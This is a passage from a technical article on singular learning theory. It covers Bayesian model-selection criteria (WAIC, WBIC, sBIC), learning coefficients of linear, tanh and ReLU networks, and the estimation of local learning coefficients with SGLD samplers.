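- The log-likelihood ratio between the truth and the model must be an analytic function of w, or Hironaka's theorem does not apply. ReLU networks can violate this. Drton and Plummer note that analytic bounds on the likelihood ratio extend the free-energy formula to some other models, including normal mixtures with known variance.
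- The parameter space must be compact, meaning closed and bounded, with a boundary that analytic inequalities describe. Otherwise the model can have a singularity at infinity, as the sine unit with unbounded frequency does.
- The prior must be smooth and positive, or such a function times an analytic function that may reach zero. If the prior vanishes at the singularities, λ can be larger. Jeffreys' prior, proportional to √(det I(w)), is an example. In the cubic model y = w³ with true w = 0, K = ½w⁶ and an ordinary prior gives λ = 1/6. Jeffreys' prior is proportional to w² and gives λ = (2 + 1)/6 = ½, the classical value. (In the two-weight model det I is zero everywhere, so Jeffreys' prior does not exist.)
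- The problem must be realisable or, failing that, have relatively finite variance. Let f be the log-likelihood ratio between the best prediction in the model and the prediction at w. The condition requires E[f] ≥ c·E[f²] for some positive constant c, so that the noise in the training loss is small wherever the excess loss is small. It also implies that all the best parameters give the same distribution.
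- The number of parameters d stays fixed while n goes to infinity.

The model of a point on a circle shows what can happen when Watanabe's condition of relatively finite variance fails. Suppose that the true point is the centre of the circle. Every w then has the same population loss, but different w give different distributions. The sample mean lies slightly to one side of the centre, and with 10,000 observations the best w fits the data better than the worst by about 250 nats on average. This advantage grows as √n, faster than any term in log n, so the free energy depends mainly on chance. The condition always holds for a wrong model with a unique best parameter and an invertible Hessian. For a wrong and singular model it may or may not hold, and Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the assumption is for real data.

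### WAIC

The formulas contain λ, which depends on the unknown truth. Statisticians have found three ways around this, none of which uses I⁻¹.

The widely applicable information criterion, WAIC, estimates the loss of the Bayesian prediction on new data. Let T_n be the training loss of that prediction, and let V_n be the sum, over the training examples, of the posterior variance of log p(y_i|x_i, w). Then

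WAIC = T_n + V_n/n

and its average equals the average loss on new data up to terms smaller than 1/n. Per training example, AIC adds d/n where WAIC adds V_n/n. In a regular, correct model V_n approaches d. In the two-weight model with true slope 1, the weights vary widely over the posterior but their product has a variance of only about 1/n, so V_n is about 1, which is the correct value. Since V_n depends on the weights only through the predictions, directions that leave the predictions unchanged add nothing to it.

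Watanabe's *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion* (2010) compares WAIC with leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each example from a posterior fitted to the others. The two differ by terms of order 1/n², but WAIC needs only one posterior instead of n. Watanabe also proves that the cross-validation error and the true generalisation error of the same fitted model add up to about 2λ/n. Each averages λ/n, so if the cross-validation error happens to be 0.8λ/n, the true error is about 1.2λ/n. WAIC also tends to move in the opposite direction to the true error, and both methods have this weakness in regular models too.

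Half the average of V_n tends to a second constant, the singular fluctuation ν. The average training loss of the Bayesian prediction, minus the loss of the true distribution, is (λ − 2ν)/n. In a regular, correct model λ and ν both equal d/2, but in a singular model they can differ, so the gap between training and test loss does not determine λ. *Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning* (2025) interprets ν as the response of the free energy to temperature, which is changed by raising the likelihood to a power.

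In Watanabe's simulations, the largest model had a theoretical error λ/n of 0.0340. The measured error averaged 0.0350, and the estimate from WAIC averaged 0.0314.

The older deviance information criterion (DIC) looks similar but evaluates the likelihood at the posterior mean of the weights. In the two-weight model with true slope 1 and a symmetric prior, the posterior covers both branches of the hyperbola equally, so its mean is the origin, where the predicted slope is 0. If the inputs have mean square 1, DIC is then one nat per example below the entropy S, however large n is, even though no prediction can have an average loss below S.

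### WBIC

The widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC) estimates the free energy. It is the average of nL_n(w) over a tempered posterior proportional to φ(w)e^(−βnL_n(w)), with β = 1/log n. Setting β below 1 gives the data less weight.

We can see why this works by ignoring the noise and the logarithmic factor in the volume law. The integral of e^(−βnK)φ is then proportional to (βn)^(−λ). Differentiating minus its logarithm with respect to β gives the average of nK, which is therefore λ/β. At β = 1/log n this average is λ log n, the term needed. Watanabe proves that some β between 0 and 1 gives the free energy exactly, and that this β approaches 1/log n. In a regular model, WBIC agrees with half of BIC in the convention used earlier, up to a difference that vanishes as n grows.

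WBIC does not reproduce the log log n term, and for some models it has a random error that grows as √(log n). Comparing the averages at two values of β gives an estimate of λ itself.

Watanabe tested WBIC and the estimates of λ on linear networks with six inputs, six outputs and one hidden layer of one to six units. The target needed three hidden units, and each data set had 500 examples. WBIC was lowest for three units in all 100 data sets. With six hidden units, the network has 72 weights, so d/2 is 36, but the theoretical λ is 17 and the estimates averaged 16.5.

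### sBIC

Drton and Plummer's singular BIC (sBIC) uses known values of λ instead of posterior samples. Choosing the right value is circular, because λ depends on the true distribution, which the analyst is trying to identify. A mixture of two unit-variance normals, for example, has λ = ¾ if the truth is a single normal and λ = 3/2 if it is a real mixture. Plugging in an estimate of the truth does not help, because λ jumps between the two values and the estimate is almost never exactly a single normal.

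Drton and Plummer average over the possibilities. For model i and a submodel j that might contain the truth, let

L_ij = P̂_i (log n)^(m_ij−1)/n^(λ_ij)

where P̂_i is the maximised likelihood of model i. The approximate marginal likelihood L_i is the average of the L_ij over the submodels of i, including i itself, with weights proportional to L_j. Since L_i appears among its own weights, each step requires solving a quadratic equation. The calculation starts with the smallest model, where sBIC is the ordinary BIC, and works upwards. Each equation has exactly one positive solution.

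Suppose that n = 1,000, model 1 is a single normal with unknown mean (so λ₁₁ = ½), and model 2 is the mixture. If the mixture improves the maximised log-likelihood by only 1 nat, its sBIC penalty is 5.5, close to the ¾ log n = 5.2 that would apply if the truth were a single normal. If it improves the log-likelihood by 50 nats, the penalty is (3/2) log n = 10.4. The ordinary BIC penalty is 10.4 in both cases, and the sBIC penalty never exceeds it.

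Watanabe points out that the smaller penalties favour larger models, which tends to improve prediction but makes it harder to reject superfluous parts. He recommends Jeffreys' prior for analysts who mainly want to find a true model of finite size.

### How the posterior chooses between regions

The free-energy formula also applies to one region of parameter space at a time. If w_A is the best parameter in region A, and λ_A is the learning coefficient there, the region's free energy is approximately

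nL_n(w_A) + λ_A log n

and the posterior probability of A is proportional to e to the minus its free energy. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) describes this as internal model selection, because the posterior compares regions of one model in the way that an analyst compares models.

If two regions fit equally well, the one with the smaller λ gains as n grows. With learning coefficients of 10 and 20, the odds in its favour grow as n^10. If they fit unequally, the preference can switch. Let region B contain the truth and have λ_B = 20, and let region A have λ_A = 10 but a loss that is higher by 0.01 nats per example. Then A has the lower free energy as long as

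0.01n < 10 log n

which holds up to about n = 9,100. At 5,000 examples A leads by 35 nats, so almost all of the posterior is in the region with the worse loss. At 20,000 examples B leads by 101 nats. Near the switch the lead changes by about 1 nat for every 110 examples. On average, then, the odds go from 100 to 1 for A to 100 to 1 for B over about 1,000 examples, which is a sudden change on the scale of n.

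The n at which the switch happens varies between training sets. The random part of the difference in total training loss has a standard deviation of about 14 nats at this sample size, which moves the switch by about 1,500 examples either way.

The terms that do not grow with n also affect when the switch happens. As *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) points out, the prior enters only through such terms, but they can matter when n is small. If the prior puts e^50 times less mass around B than around A, B starts 50 nats behind, and the switch comes at about 14,600 examples instead of 9,100.

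## How large is the learning coefficient of a layered network?

For most neural networks, nobody knows λ exactly. The main exception is the deep linear network, whose output is a product of weight matrices applied to the input. In 2024, Miki Aoyagi published a formula for its λ that covers any depth and widths. For networks with ReLU or tanh units, researchers have exact values in a few cases and upper bounds in others. According to these results, λ is far below d/2 when the target is simple and much closer to it when the target uses most of what the network can represent.

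### Deep linear networks

Suppose that the layers have widths h_0 (the input) to h_L (the output), that there are no biases, and that the target is a matrix of rank r. Every layer needs r dimensions to carry the target, which leaves a spare width of h_i − r. Sort the spare widths from smallest to largest as s_0, s_1, …, s_L, and let k be the largest number for which

k·s_k ≤ s_0 + s_1 + … + s_k

Only these k + 1 spare widths affect λ, so very wide layers drop out. Let T be their sum, Q the sum of their squares, and b the remainder when T is divided by k. In this notation, the formula of Aoyagi is

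λ = ½r(h_0 + h_L − r) + ¼(T²/k − Q + b(k − b)/k)

m = b(k − b) + 1

The first term of λ is half the number of parameters needed to describe a matrix of rank r. The second comes from constraining the rest of the product to be zero. For a chain of L single weights with true slope 0, all the spare widths are 1, and the formula gives λ = ½ and m = L, the same values obtained from the zeta function.

Two properties make these networks solvable. First, unless the inputs are redundant, K lies between two constant multiples of the squared distance from the product to the target matrix, so λ does not depend on the details of the data. Second, the networks are symmetric under changes of basis between layers. *Geometry of the Fibers of the Multiplication Map* (Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi, 2024) uses such changes of basis to sort all sequences of matrices with given widths into finitely many types. Each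 type is defined by how many dimensions survive from each layer to each later one.

Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi then calculate the codimension of W_0, which is d minus the dimension of its largest piece, and find that it is twice Aoyagi's λ. In general, half the codimension is only an upper bound on λ. For K = w₁²w₂⁴, W_0 consists of two lines in the plane, so half the codimension is ½, but λ is ¼. They call deep linear networks "mildly singular" because their λ equals the upper bound. A ReLU or tanh between the layers rules out most changes of basis, so this classification no longer applies.

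### Three-by-three layers

The table gives λ for L layers of 3-by-3 matrices.

| Layers | d/2 | λ, target of rank 0 | λ, rank 1 | λ, rank 2 | λ, rank 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 9 | 3.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 13.5 | 3 | 4 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 or more | 18 or more | 3 | 4 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

A single layer is a regular model with nine parameters, so λ = 4.5. For a rank-1 target, λ is 4 for any network with two or more layers, while d/2 grows by 4.5 with each added layer. With two layers and 10,000 examples, the penalty λ log n is about 37 nats, compared with 83 for BIC.

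Most of the gap between λ and d/2 comes from using several matrices to represent one 3-by-3 matrix. Replacing the deep network with a single layer, which represents the same functions, would reduce the coefficient from d/2 to 4.5. The singularities lower it by only another 0.5 for the rank-1 target, and not at all for a target of rank 2 or 3.

Larger networks show the same pattern. If every layer has width 100 and the target is zero, λ is 5,000 for one layer, 3,750 for two and 2,525 for a hundred, while d/2 rises from 5,000 to 500,000. Additional layers do not raise λ, but they lower it by at most about half. Aoyagi suggests that the fall in λ with depth is one reason deep networks work well. In linear networks, this benefit is limited and depends on a low-rank target.

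λ also stops growing once the network is wide enough. In a two-layer network with three inputs, three outputs and a rank-1 target, λ is 2.5 with one hidden unit, 3.5 with two, 4 with three, and 4.5 with four or more.

For the rank-1 target, a network with L ≥ 2 layers has multiplicity m = 2L − 3, which is 17 at L = 10. With 10,000 examples, the term (m − 1) log log n is then about 36 nats and cancels nearly all of λ log n. The constant that the expansion leaves out must therefore matter at this sample size.

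### Counting curved directions

In the two-layer network with the rank-1 target, the rank of the Hessian of K, which counts the directions in which the loss curves upward, depends on which true parameter one chooses. If the two matrices have ranks p and q, the Hessian has rank 9 − (3 − p)(3 − q). Estimating λ as half this rank therefore gives different values at different true parameters.

| Ranks of the two matrices | Hessian rank | Half the rank | Local learning coefficient |
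|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 5 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 1 and 2 | 7 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 2 and 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 and 3 | 9 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The local coefficient is at least half the rank and can be much larger. The network's λ is the smallest local coefficient, which is 4.

*Symmetries and Singularities* (Varadarajan, More and colleagues, 2026) analyses the most degenerate solution, where both matrices have rank 1. Of the 18 directions there, five have positive curvature and contribute 5/2 to λ. In suitable coordinates, K is constant in five more. The remaining eight coordinates form two 2-by-2 matrices P and Q, and K grows as the squared size of their product PQ. K is therefore of fourth order in these eight directions, so the Hessian is zero along them.

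Their contribution depends on the largest family of pairs with PQ = 0, in which both matrices have rank 1 and P maps the only direction Q can output to zero. Choosing Q takes three parameters and choosing P then takes two, so the family has dimension 5 and codimension 3. The contribution is 3/2, so λ = 5/2 + 3/2 = 4.

### Attention heads and low-rank adapters

Varadarajan and colleagues apply the two-layer formula to the query and key matrices of an attention head, with the rest of the network frozen. They assume that every change in the product of these matrices alters the attention probabilities for some input. K is then equivalent to the squared error in the product, as in a linear network.

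For an attention head in GPT-2 small, the model width is 768 and the head width is 64, so the two matrices have 98,304 weights in total and d/2 is 49,152. If the target product has the full rank of 64, λ is 47,104, or 96% of d/2. It falls to 29,920 (61%) for a target of rank 16 and to 24,064 (49%) for a target of zero. The head's symmetry accounts for the 4% reduction at full rank, and any further reduction requires a target of lower rank.

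Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune large models, adds a product of two narrow trainable matrices to a frozen weight matrix. *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation* (Ferry, Monod and Yano, 2026) approximates the network as linear in this update. A covariance matrix built from the layer's inputs and the gradients that reach the layer determines which updates are detectable from the data. If all the relevant low-rank updates are detectable, λ has the two-layer linear value. Otherwise there are additional solutions and λ can differ, so it depends on the frozen network as well as on the adapter. In the paper's experiments, this covariance varied strongly between layers. Its zero eigenvalues did not always make low-rank updates undetectable, so a degenerate covariance does not by itself rule out the linear value.

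### Networks with one hidden layer

Suppose that a network computes Σ a_h tanh(b_h x) with H hidden units, and the target is zero. Watanabe (2026), in *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning*, quotes an exact formula for this case. If s is √H rounded down,

λ = (H + s² + s)/(4s + 2)

With 100 units λ is 5, whereas d/2 is 100.

The Taylor series of tanh explains why λ is so small. For the output to be near zero, the coefficients of x, x³, x⁵ and so on must be near zero. These are proportional to Σ a_h b_h, Σ a_h b_h³, Σ a_h b_h⁵ and so on. If the incoming weights b_h all have a small size t, the sums shrink like t, t³ and t⁵, so the later ones are negligible whatever the outgoing weights a_h are. Smaller incoming weights take up less prior volume but leave fewer conditions on the outgoing weights. At the best trade-off between the two, only about √H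 conditions remain.

*Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) extends this argument to several inputs and outputs and to other analytic activations, for networks with no biases and φ(0) = 0. Each hidden unit that the target needs contributes half its number of weights to the bound. The surplus units contribute half of a count of Taylor coefficients. The coefficients are counted in increasing order of degree, as long as the sum of their degrees does not exceed the number of surplus incoming weights and their number does not exceed the number of surplus outgoing weights. If only part of the last coefficient's degree fits within the first limit, that fraction is counted.

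For the 100 tanh units, the terms have degrees 1, 3, 5 and so on. The first ten degrees add up to exactly 100, which gives λ = 5 again. The activation e^z − 1 has a term of every degree, so a total of 100 covers about 13.6 terms, and the bound is 6.8.

Surplus units can also copy a unit that the target needs, instead of having weights near zero. In a tanh network with one input and one output, a single surplus unit adds ½ to the bound if its weights are near zero, but only ¼ if it is a copy. For up to nine surplus units, copying gives a bound at least as low as near-zero weights do.

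The bound equals the known exact values for tanh networks with one input, but it is not always tight. For two linear 3-by-3 layers with a target of zero, it gives 4.5, while the true value is 3.5.

Watanabe uses a related bound to compare two ways of training a wide tanh network on a target of zero. With 100 inputs, 100 outputs and 10,000 hidden units, fixing the incoming weights at random values gives a regular model with a million parameters and λ = 500,000. Training both layers gives a singular model with twice as many parameters, but λ is at most 13,737. Both values require n to be much larger than the number of hidden units. The target of zero is the most favourable case for the singular model because it makes every hidden unit surplus. Watanabe notes that it is not known how λ depends on network size in general.

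For one hidden layer of ReLUs, Aoyagi divides the input space into regions where each unit is either off or linear. After removing units that are always off, she sorts the rest into groups and adds up the formula for linear networks over the groups, counting the bias as an extra input. If each unit forms its own group, a unit with N inputs and M outputs contributes (N + M)/2. The unit has N + M + 1 parameters, and its contribution is half the number left after subtracting one for the rescaling symmetry. With a softmax output, the differences between class scores replace the scores.

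### Deep ReLU networks

*Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases* gives an upper bound on the learning coefficient of deeper ReLU networks. It assumes that the data come from a smaller ReLU network (the target network) with Gaussian noise. The model must have at least as many layers as the target network, and each of its hidden layers must be at least as wide as the corresponding target layer. Any additional layers must be at least as wide as the target network's last hidden layer.

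If the inputs are bounded or never negative, λ is at most half the number of parameters in the target network, however large the model is. The proof constructs a large set of good parameters in which negative weights and biases switch off the surplus units. Positive biases keep the signal-carrying units in the additional layers active, so these layers act linearly and the last layer can compensate for them.

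When inputs are unbounded and can take either sign, no bias can keep a surplus unit in the first hidden layer off for every input. The unit's weights to the needed units in the next layer must therefore be close to zero, and each of these weights adds ½ to the bound. Together they add half the number of surplus units in the first hidden layer times the width of the target network's next layer.

For example, a target network with ten inputs, two hidden layers of five units and one output has 91 parameters. A model with four hidden layers of 1,000 units has about 3 million. The model's learning coefficient λ is at most 45.5 for bounded inputs and at most 2,533 in general, while d/2 is about 1.5 million.

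The bound on the free energy also includes a constant that grows with the model's width but not with n. In this example, switching off a surplus unit after the first hidden layer requires at least five weights and a bias to be negative. Under an independent prior symmetric around zero, this has probability 1/64, which adds 4.2 nats to the bound. The 2,985 such units together add about 12,000 nats, while 45.5 log n is 419 nats at 10,000 examples. The total is still far below the BIC penalty of 14 million, but at this sample size λ log n is a small part of the bound.

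### Exact algorithms and open cases

*Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) gives the first algorithm that computes λ exactly for any two-parameter model whose K is equivalent to a polynomial. The algorithm plots each term of K as a point whose coordinates are the exponents of the two parameters, then takes the convex hull of everything above and to the right of these points. In suitable coordinates, if the diagonal enters this region at (δ, δ), then λ = 1/δ. For w₁²w₂⁴, the region has its corner at (2, 4) and the diagonal enters at (4, 4), so λ = ¼.

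Unsuitable coordinates can give the wrong value of λ. For K = (w₁ + w₂)², the diagonal enters the Newton polyhedron at (1, 1), which suggests λ = 1, but using w₁ + w₂ as a coordinate gives the correct value of ½. Earlier methods could keep changing coordinates forever. The new algorithm always stops, and the number of steps grows at most quadratically with the polynomial's degree. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues applied it to networks with polynomial activations that reuse the same two weights in every layer, and found that λ can fall as layers are added.

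*A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities* (Graziani, 2026) studies larger polynomial networks, with targets that require the whole architecture. Let d′ be the number of parameters left after removing the continuous symmetries. If the Fisher matrix has rank d′ at every true parameter, λ is d′/2. If the rank drops to ρ at a true parameter inside the parameter space, λ is at most (d′ + ρ)/4, because ρ directions contribute ½ each and the other d′ − ρ, in which K is at least of fourth order, contribute at most ¼ each.

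Exact values are also known for some models outside deep learning, including certain mixture and factor models. No general exact formula exists for ReLU networks with two or more hidden layers, tanh networks with several inputs, or complete transformers. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi consider exact calculation generally impossible for realistic networks. Researchers therefore estimate λ numerically. Lau and colleagues checked their estimates against Aoyagi's formula on linear networks with up to 100 million parameters.

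## How is the degeneracy of a trained network measured?

The most direct method is to compute the eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix, or of the Hessian of the training loss, at the trained weights. Levent Sagun and colleagues did this for the Hessians of small trained networks in 2016 and 2017. Nearly all the eigenvalues lay in a bulk around zero, with a few large ones outside it. In 2018, Pennington and Worah derived the Fisher spectrum of a very wide network with one hidden layer and random weights, and found that such networks are generically non-degenerate if they are nonlinear. Karakida, Akaho and Amari showed in 2019 that as wide random networks get wider, their average Fisher eigenvalue shrinks and their largest grows. A network can therefore have a few large eigenvalues and many tiny ones before training, so this pattern is not evidence that training found a degenerate solution.

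### Exact zeros and small eigenvalues

Rounding errors prevent a computer from distinguishing an eigenvalue of zero from one of, say, 10⁻¹⁵. Showing that an eigenvalue is exactly zero requires an argument based on the architecture or the data.

In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) measured Fisher spectra in Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters and 154 public training checkpoints. They had the model predict closing brackets in strings of nested brackets and scored its predictions at 5,475 positions. They divided the model into 144 components: 128 attention heads and 16 multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the fully connected blocks that follow attention. They then varied the weights of one component at a time and kept the rest of the model fixed.

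Even one head has 2.1 million parameters, so its Fisher matrix is too large to write out. A program can still multiply the matrix by a vector using a few gradient calculations. The Lanczos method estimates the distribution of eigenvalues from a short series of these products. Ji and colleagues used 32 products from each of four random starting vectors.

Some of the zeros in this experiment are exact. An MLP in Pythia-1B has 33.6 million parameters, but it affects the prediction at each position only through a vector of 2,048 numbers. With 5,475 positions, the rank of its Fisher matrix is at most 5,475 × 2,048, or about 11.2 million, so at least two thirds of the eigenvalues are zero for lack of data. An attention head has too few parameters for this limit to matter, but changes of basis between its value and output matrices give it 256² = 65,536 null directions, about 3% of its parameters.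 More data would not remove these.

The smallest eigenvalues the method resolved were around 10⁻⁹. No gap separated the small eigenvalues from the large ones, so any count of "nearly zero" eigenvalues depends on the cut-off.

The sizes of the eigenvalues also depend on the units of the weights. Ji and colleagues measured each weight in units of the typical weight in its matrix at the end of training. In these units, the trace of a component's Fisher matrix fell during training by a median factor of 9.4, with a late rise. They also measured seven components using the typical weight at each checkpoint as the unit, and in six of them the trace was higher at the end of training than at the start. A falling trace alone is therefore poor evidence that a network is becoming more degenerate.

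### Counting the directions that data resolve

David MacKay proposed a way to tie the cut-off to the data in 1992. Suppose that the prior variance along an eigenvector with eigenvalue μ is r². Let τ be the weight on the average loss in the posterior, which is n in an ordinary posterior and nβ in a tempered one. The data reduce the variance to 1/(τμ + 1/r²), and so remove a fraction

τr²μ/(1 + τr²μ)

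of it. The sum of these fractions over all eigenvectors is the number of parameters that the data determine. This is the same effective number of parameters that appears when engineers damp the Fisher matrix, with ε = 1/(τr²).

In Pythia-1B, the number of determined parameters never levelled off as τr² increased. It grew about fourfold for every tenfold increase in τr² between 10⁴ and 10⁶, and faster above 10⁶, as the smallest eigenvalues began to contribute. Based on the medians Ji and colleagues report, a typical head has roughly 300 of its 2.1 million parameters determined at τr² = 10⁴ and 4,300 at 10⁶. Most directions are very flat, but one cannot identify a single true dimension for the head from these data.

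MacKay's count uses only second derivatives. At the origin of the two-weight model with true slope 0, both eigenvalues are zero, so the count is 0 for any amount of data, although λ = ½. Detecting the fourth-order rise of the loss near the origin requires moving the weights a finite distance.

### Estimating the local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient (LLC) applies the volume law near one parameter setting w\*. Within a small ball around w\* where no parameter has a lower population loss, the volume of parameters with L(w) ≤ L(w\*) + ε shrinks as ε^λ(w\*), up to a power of log(1/ε). The exponent λ(w\*) is the LLC. Lau and colleagues also require w\* to be at least as degenerate as any parameter in the ball with the same loss, because otherwise the exponent would describe a more degenerate neighbour rather than w\*.

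Nobody can measure this volume by drawing random points from the ball, since practically none would have low loss. The estimator instead uses a density proportional to e^(−τL(w)), which favours low loss. By the same argument as for WBIC, the average excess loss under this density is λ/τ for large τ if the multiplicity is 1, so multiplying it by τ gives λ. With the training loss in place of the population loss and τ = nβ, the estimator is

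λ̂(w\*) = nβ (E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w\*))

where E averages over the tempered density.

The value of β is again 1/log n, so the total excess loss is about λ log n. This grows with n, but the change caused by noise in the training loss does not. In a regular model with w\* at the true parameter, the noise lowers the estimate by a fraction β on average, or about 9% for 100,000 examples. This error vanishes in the quadratic approximation if w\* is instead the minimum of the training loss. That is reassuring because w\* comes from training in practice, and Lau and colleagues had worried about using the same data both to find w\* and to measure the loss around it.

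Sampling inside a ball is awkward, so Lau and colleagues replace its hard boundary with a Gaussian pull towards w\*. The density becomes proportional to

exp(−nβL_n(w) − ½γ|w − w\*|²)

They conjecture, but have not proved, that this version gives the same coefficient under suitable conditions on γ. If the loss is a quadratic bowl with its minimum at w\*, the estimator can be worked out exactly:

λ̂ = ½ Σ_j nβμ_j/(nβμ_j + γ)

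This is half of MacKay's count with r² = 1/γ.

The pull makes the estimate depend on the units of the weights, though the LLC itself does not. In the two-weight model with true slope 1, λ(w\*) = ½ everywhere on the hyperbola ab = 1. With 1,000 examples and γ = 100, the quadratic formula gives about 0.37 at (1, 1) and 0.50 at (100, 0.01), where the curvature is much higher. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, report that suitable preconditioning, which rescales the steps and the noise, makes the estimates invariant to rescaling in ReLU networks.

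The logarithm in the volume law causes a different error, which remains even with perfect sampling. For the two-weight model with true slope 0, the average can be calculated exactly if the training loss equals its population value. At the origin with γ = 1, the resulting estimate of λ is 0.35 for 1,000 examples and 0.42 for a million, while the true value is ½. The error shrinks only as (m − 1)/log(nβ), where m is the multiplicity.

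### Sampling with SGLD

Lau and colleagues draw the samples by stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). The chain starts at w\*, and each step changes the weights by

Δw = (η/2)[−nβ∇L_B(w) + γ(w\* − w)] + noise

Here L_B is the average loss on a small random batch of training examples, η is the step size, and the noise added to each weight is Gaussian with variance η. The program records the batch loss at every step, discards the losses from the early part of the chain and averages the rest. Each step takes about as much computation as a step of ordinary training.

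The step size matters most. Along a direction with curvature μ, the chain needs about 2/(η(nβμ + γ)) steps to settle. For the largest networks in their tests, Lau and colleagues used a million examples, η = 2 × 10⁻⁸ and 50,000 steps. At these settings, the chain does not settle along directions with curvature below about 0.03, so those directions contribute too little to the estimate. A larger step would help, but once ηnβμ exceeds 4 along the steepest direction, the chain overshoots further at every step, and the estimate is far too high or the calculation fails.

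Without a known answer, users have to judge the settings from the chain itself:

- *Acceptance probability.* An exact sampler would reject some steps to correct for numerical error. Lau and colleagues calculate how often it would accept them, and aim for 90 to 95%. A lower figure means that the step size is too large. (Their written advice is to increase the step size in this case, which would make the error worse.)
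- *Loss trace.* The recorded loss should have stopped rising, because even a slow rise can mean a serious underestimate. In their main experiments, Lau and colleagues discard the first 90% of each chain.
- *Strength of the pull.* They recommend a γ between 1 and 10 for chains that misbehave. If γ is too large, it overwhelms the gradient and the samples reflect the pull rather than the loss.
- *Negative estimates.* These mean that the chain found weights with lower loss than w\*, often because w\* was not a local minimum.

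At γ = 1, the pull toward w\* has little effect on such short chains. With η = 2 × 10⁻⁸, it would need about 100 million steps to have a substantial effect, which is 2,000 times the length of the chain. In flat directions, the chain stays near w\* mainly because it stops early. Noise alone moves each weight by about √(η × steps), which is 0.03 for these settings.

### Tests on linear networks, ReLU networks and ResNet18

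Furman and Lau tested whether small batches distort the estimate, using a ReLU network with ten inputs, two hidden layers of 20 units and ten outputs, and between 100 and 100,000 examples. SGLD gave nearly the same estimates as a slower method that computes gradients on all the data and corrects each step, which rules out batch noise as a major problem in that network. The true value is unknown, so this agreement does not show that either method is accurate.

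Lau and colleagues checked the estimates against theory using 545 randomly generated deep linear networks in six size classes, from about 1,000 to 100 million parameters. The estimates closely followed the values given by Aoyagi's formula for such networks across the whole range, both at the true parameters and, in a second experiment, at weights found by training.

The test favoured the estimator in some respects. The data had no noise, so the training loss at the true parameters was exactly zero. The researchers could tune the step size for each size class while knowing the correct answers. They also compared the estimates with the global coefficient, which is the smallest LLC among all solutions, without knowing the LLC at the solution they had drawn. At many solutions of a linear network, the LLC is half the number of curved directions, which can also be found from the Hessian.

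Lau and colleagues then trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. They varied the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.2, the batch size from 16 to 1,024 and the momentum from 0 to 0.9, one at a time, with five random seeds for each setting. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum were all associated with lower LLC estimates and higher test accuracy. The training loss reached zero in most runs, so it could not have distinguished those runs. Stronger weight decay also lowered the LLC estimates.

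Nobody knows the true LLC of these networks, so only comparisons between the estimates are informative. The chains had at most 3,000 steps with η = 2 × 10⁻⁷, which by the calculation above is too short for directions with curvature below about 0.7. Such directions contribute to the estimate roughly in proportion to their curvature. A setting that lowered curvature without changing the true LLC would therefore also have lowered the estimate.

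### Which sampler works best?

Mathematical guarantees for SGLD usually assume that the gradient grows no faster than linearly with distance. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, prove that this assumption fails for deep linear networks. With N layers, the loss is a polynomial of degree 2N, so for two or more layers the gradient grows faster than linearly.

A sampling chain can diverge even for a single weight with loss ¼w⁴. Without noise or a localising pull, one step takes w to w(1 − ½ηnβw²). If |w| exceeds 2/√(ηnβ), each step increases |w| by a larger factor than the last. Gaussian noise will eventually push any chain past this threshold, although with a small step size this may take far longer than anyone runs it. Hitchcock and Hoogland conclude that theory does not yet explain why short local chains give useful estimates.

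They therefore built a benchmark from deep linear networks in which the exact LLC at the chosen solution is known. The benchmark has two kinds of solution, special and generic. At a special solution, every weight matrix has the same rank as the target, which makes the solution as degenerate as possible. At a generic solution, the weight matrices have random ranks, and the solution is usually less degenerate. Finding the exact LLC at a generic solution requires solving a series of integer optimisation problems, so the networks with generic solutions had at most about 10,000 parameters. Those with special solutions had up to 100 million.

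Hitchcock and Hoogland compared five samplers. Two versions of SGLD performed best on the larger networks. They adapt each weight's step size to its recent gradients, as the optimisers RMSProp and Adam do. Both were accurate over a wider range of step sizes than the other samplers, varied less between runs and more often ranked two networks correctly. Plain SGLD could also give the right average, but only at step sizes where many of its chains failed. Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer the RMSProp version because its failures are obvious. When the step size is too large, its estimates far exceed d/2, which is impossible for a true LLC, or the calculation breaks down. The RMSProp version's advantage was less clear in networks with 100,000 parameters, and smaller at 100 million than at 10 million.

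The samplers ranked differently on the smaller networks. Two that use momentum, SGHMC and SGNHT, did best across both kinds of solution. The RMSProp and Adam versions gave estimates that were too high at generic solutions, and Hitchcock and Hoogland could not explain why. Plain SGLD was accurate at generic solutions but gave estimates that were too low at special ones.

Fourth-order directions may explain this last result. At the special solution of the two-layer 3-by-3 network with a rank-1 target, for example, they account for 1.5 of the LLC of 4. With a million examples and coefficients near 1, the loss confines the chain to a distance of about 0.004 in a quadratic direction but 0.06 in a fourth-order one. A random walk needs about 270 times as many steps to cover the larger distance. A chain that is too short therefore measures the contribution of the quadratic directions but misses part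 of the contribution of the fourth-order ones. Multiplicity can't be the main cause, because in these small networks it would lower the estimate by only about 0.5 at most, and the true values are typically in the hundreds.

These errors could mislead someone tracking a network through training. If the weights move from a generic solution to a more degenerate one, both plain SGLD and the RMSProp version would exaggerate the fall in the LLC. Deep linear networks are also only mildly singular, so the benchmark does not include stronger degeneracy, such as that of K = w₁²w₂⁴.

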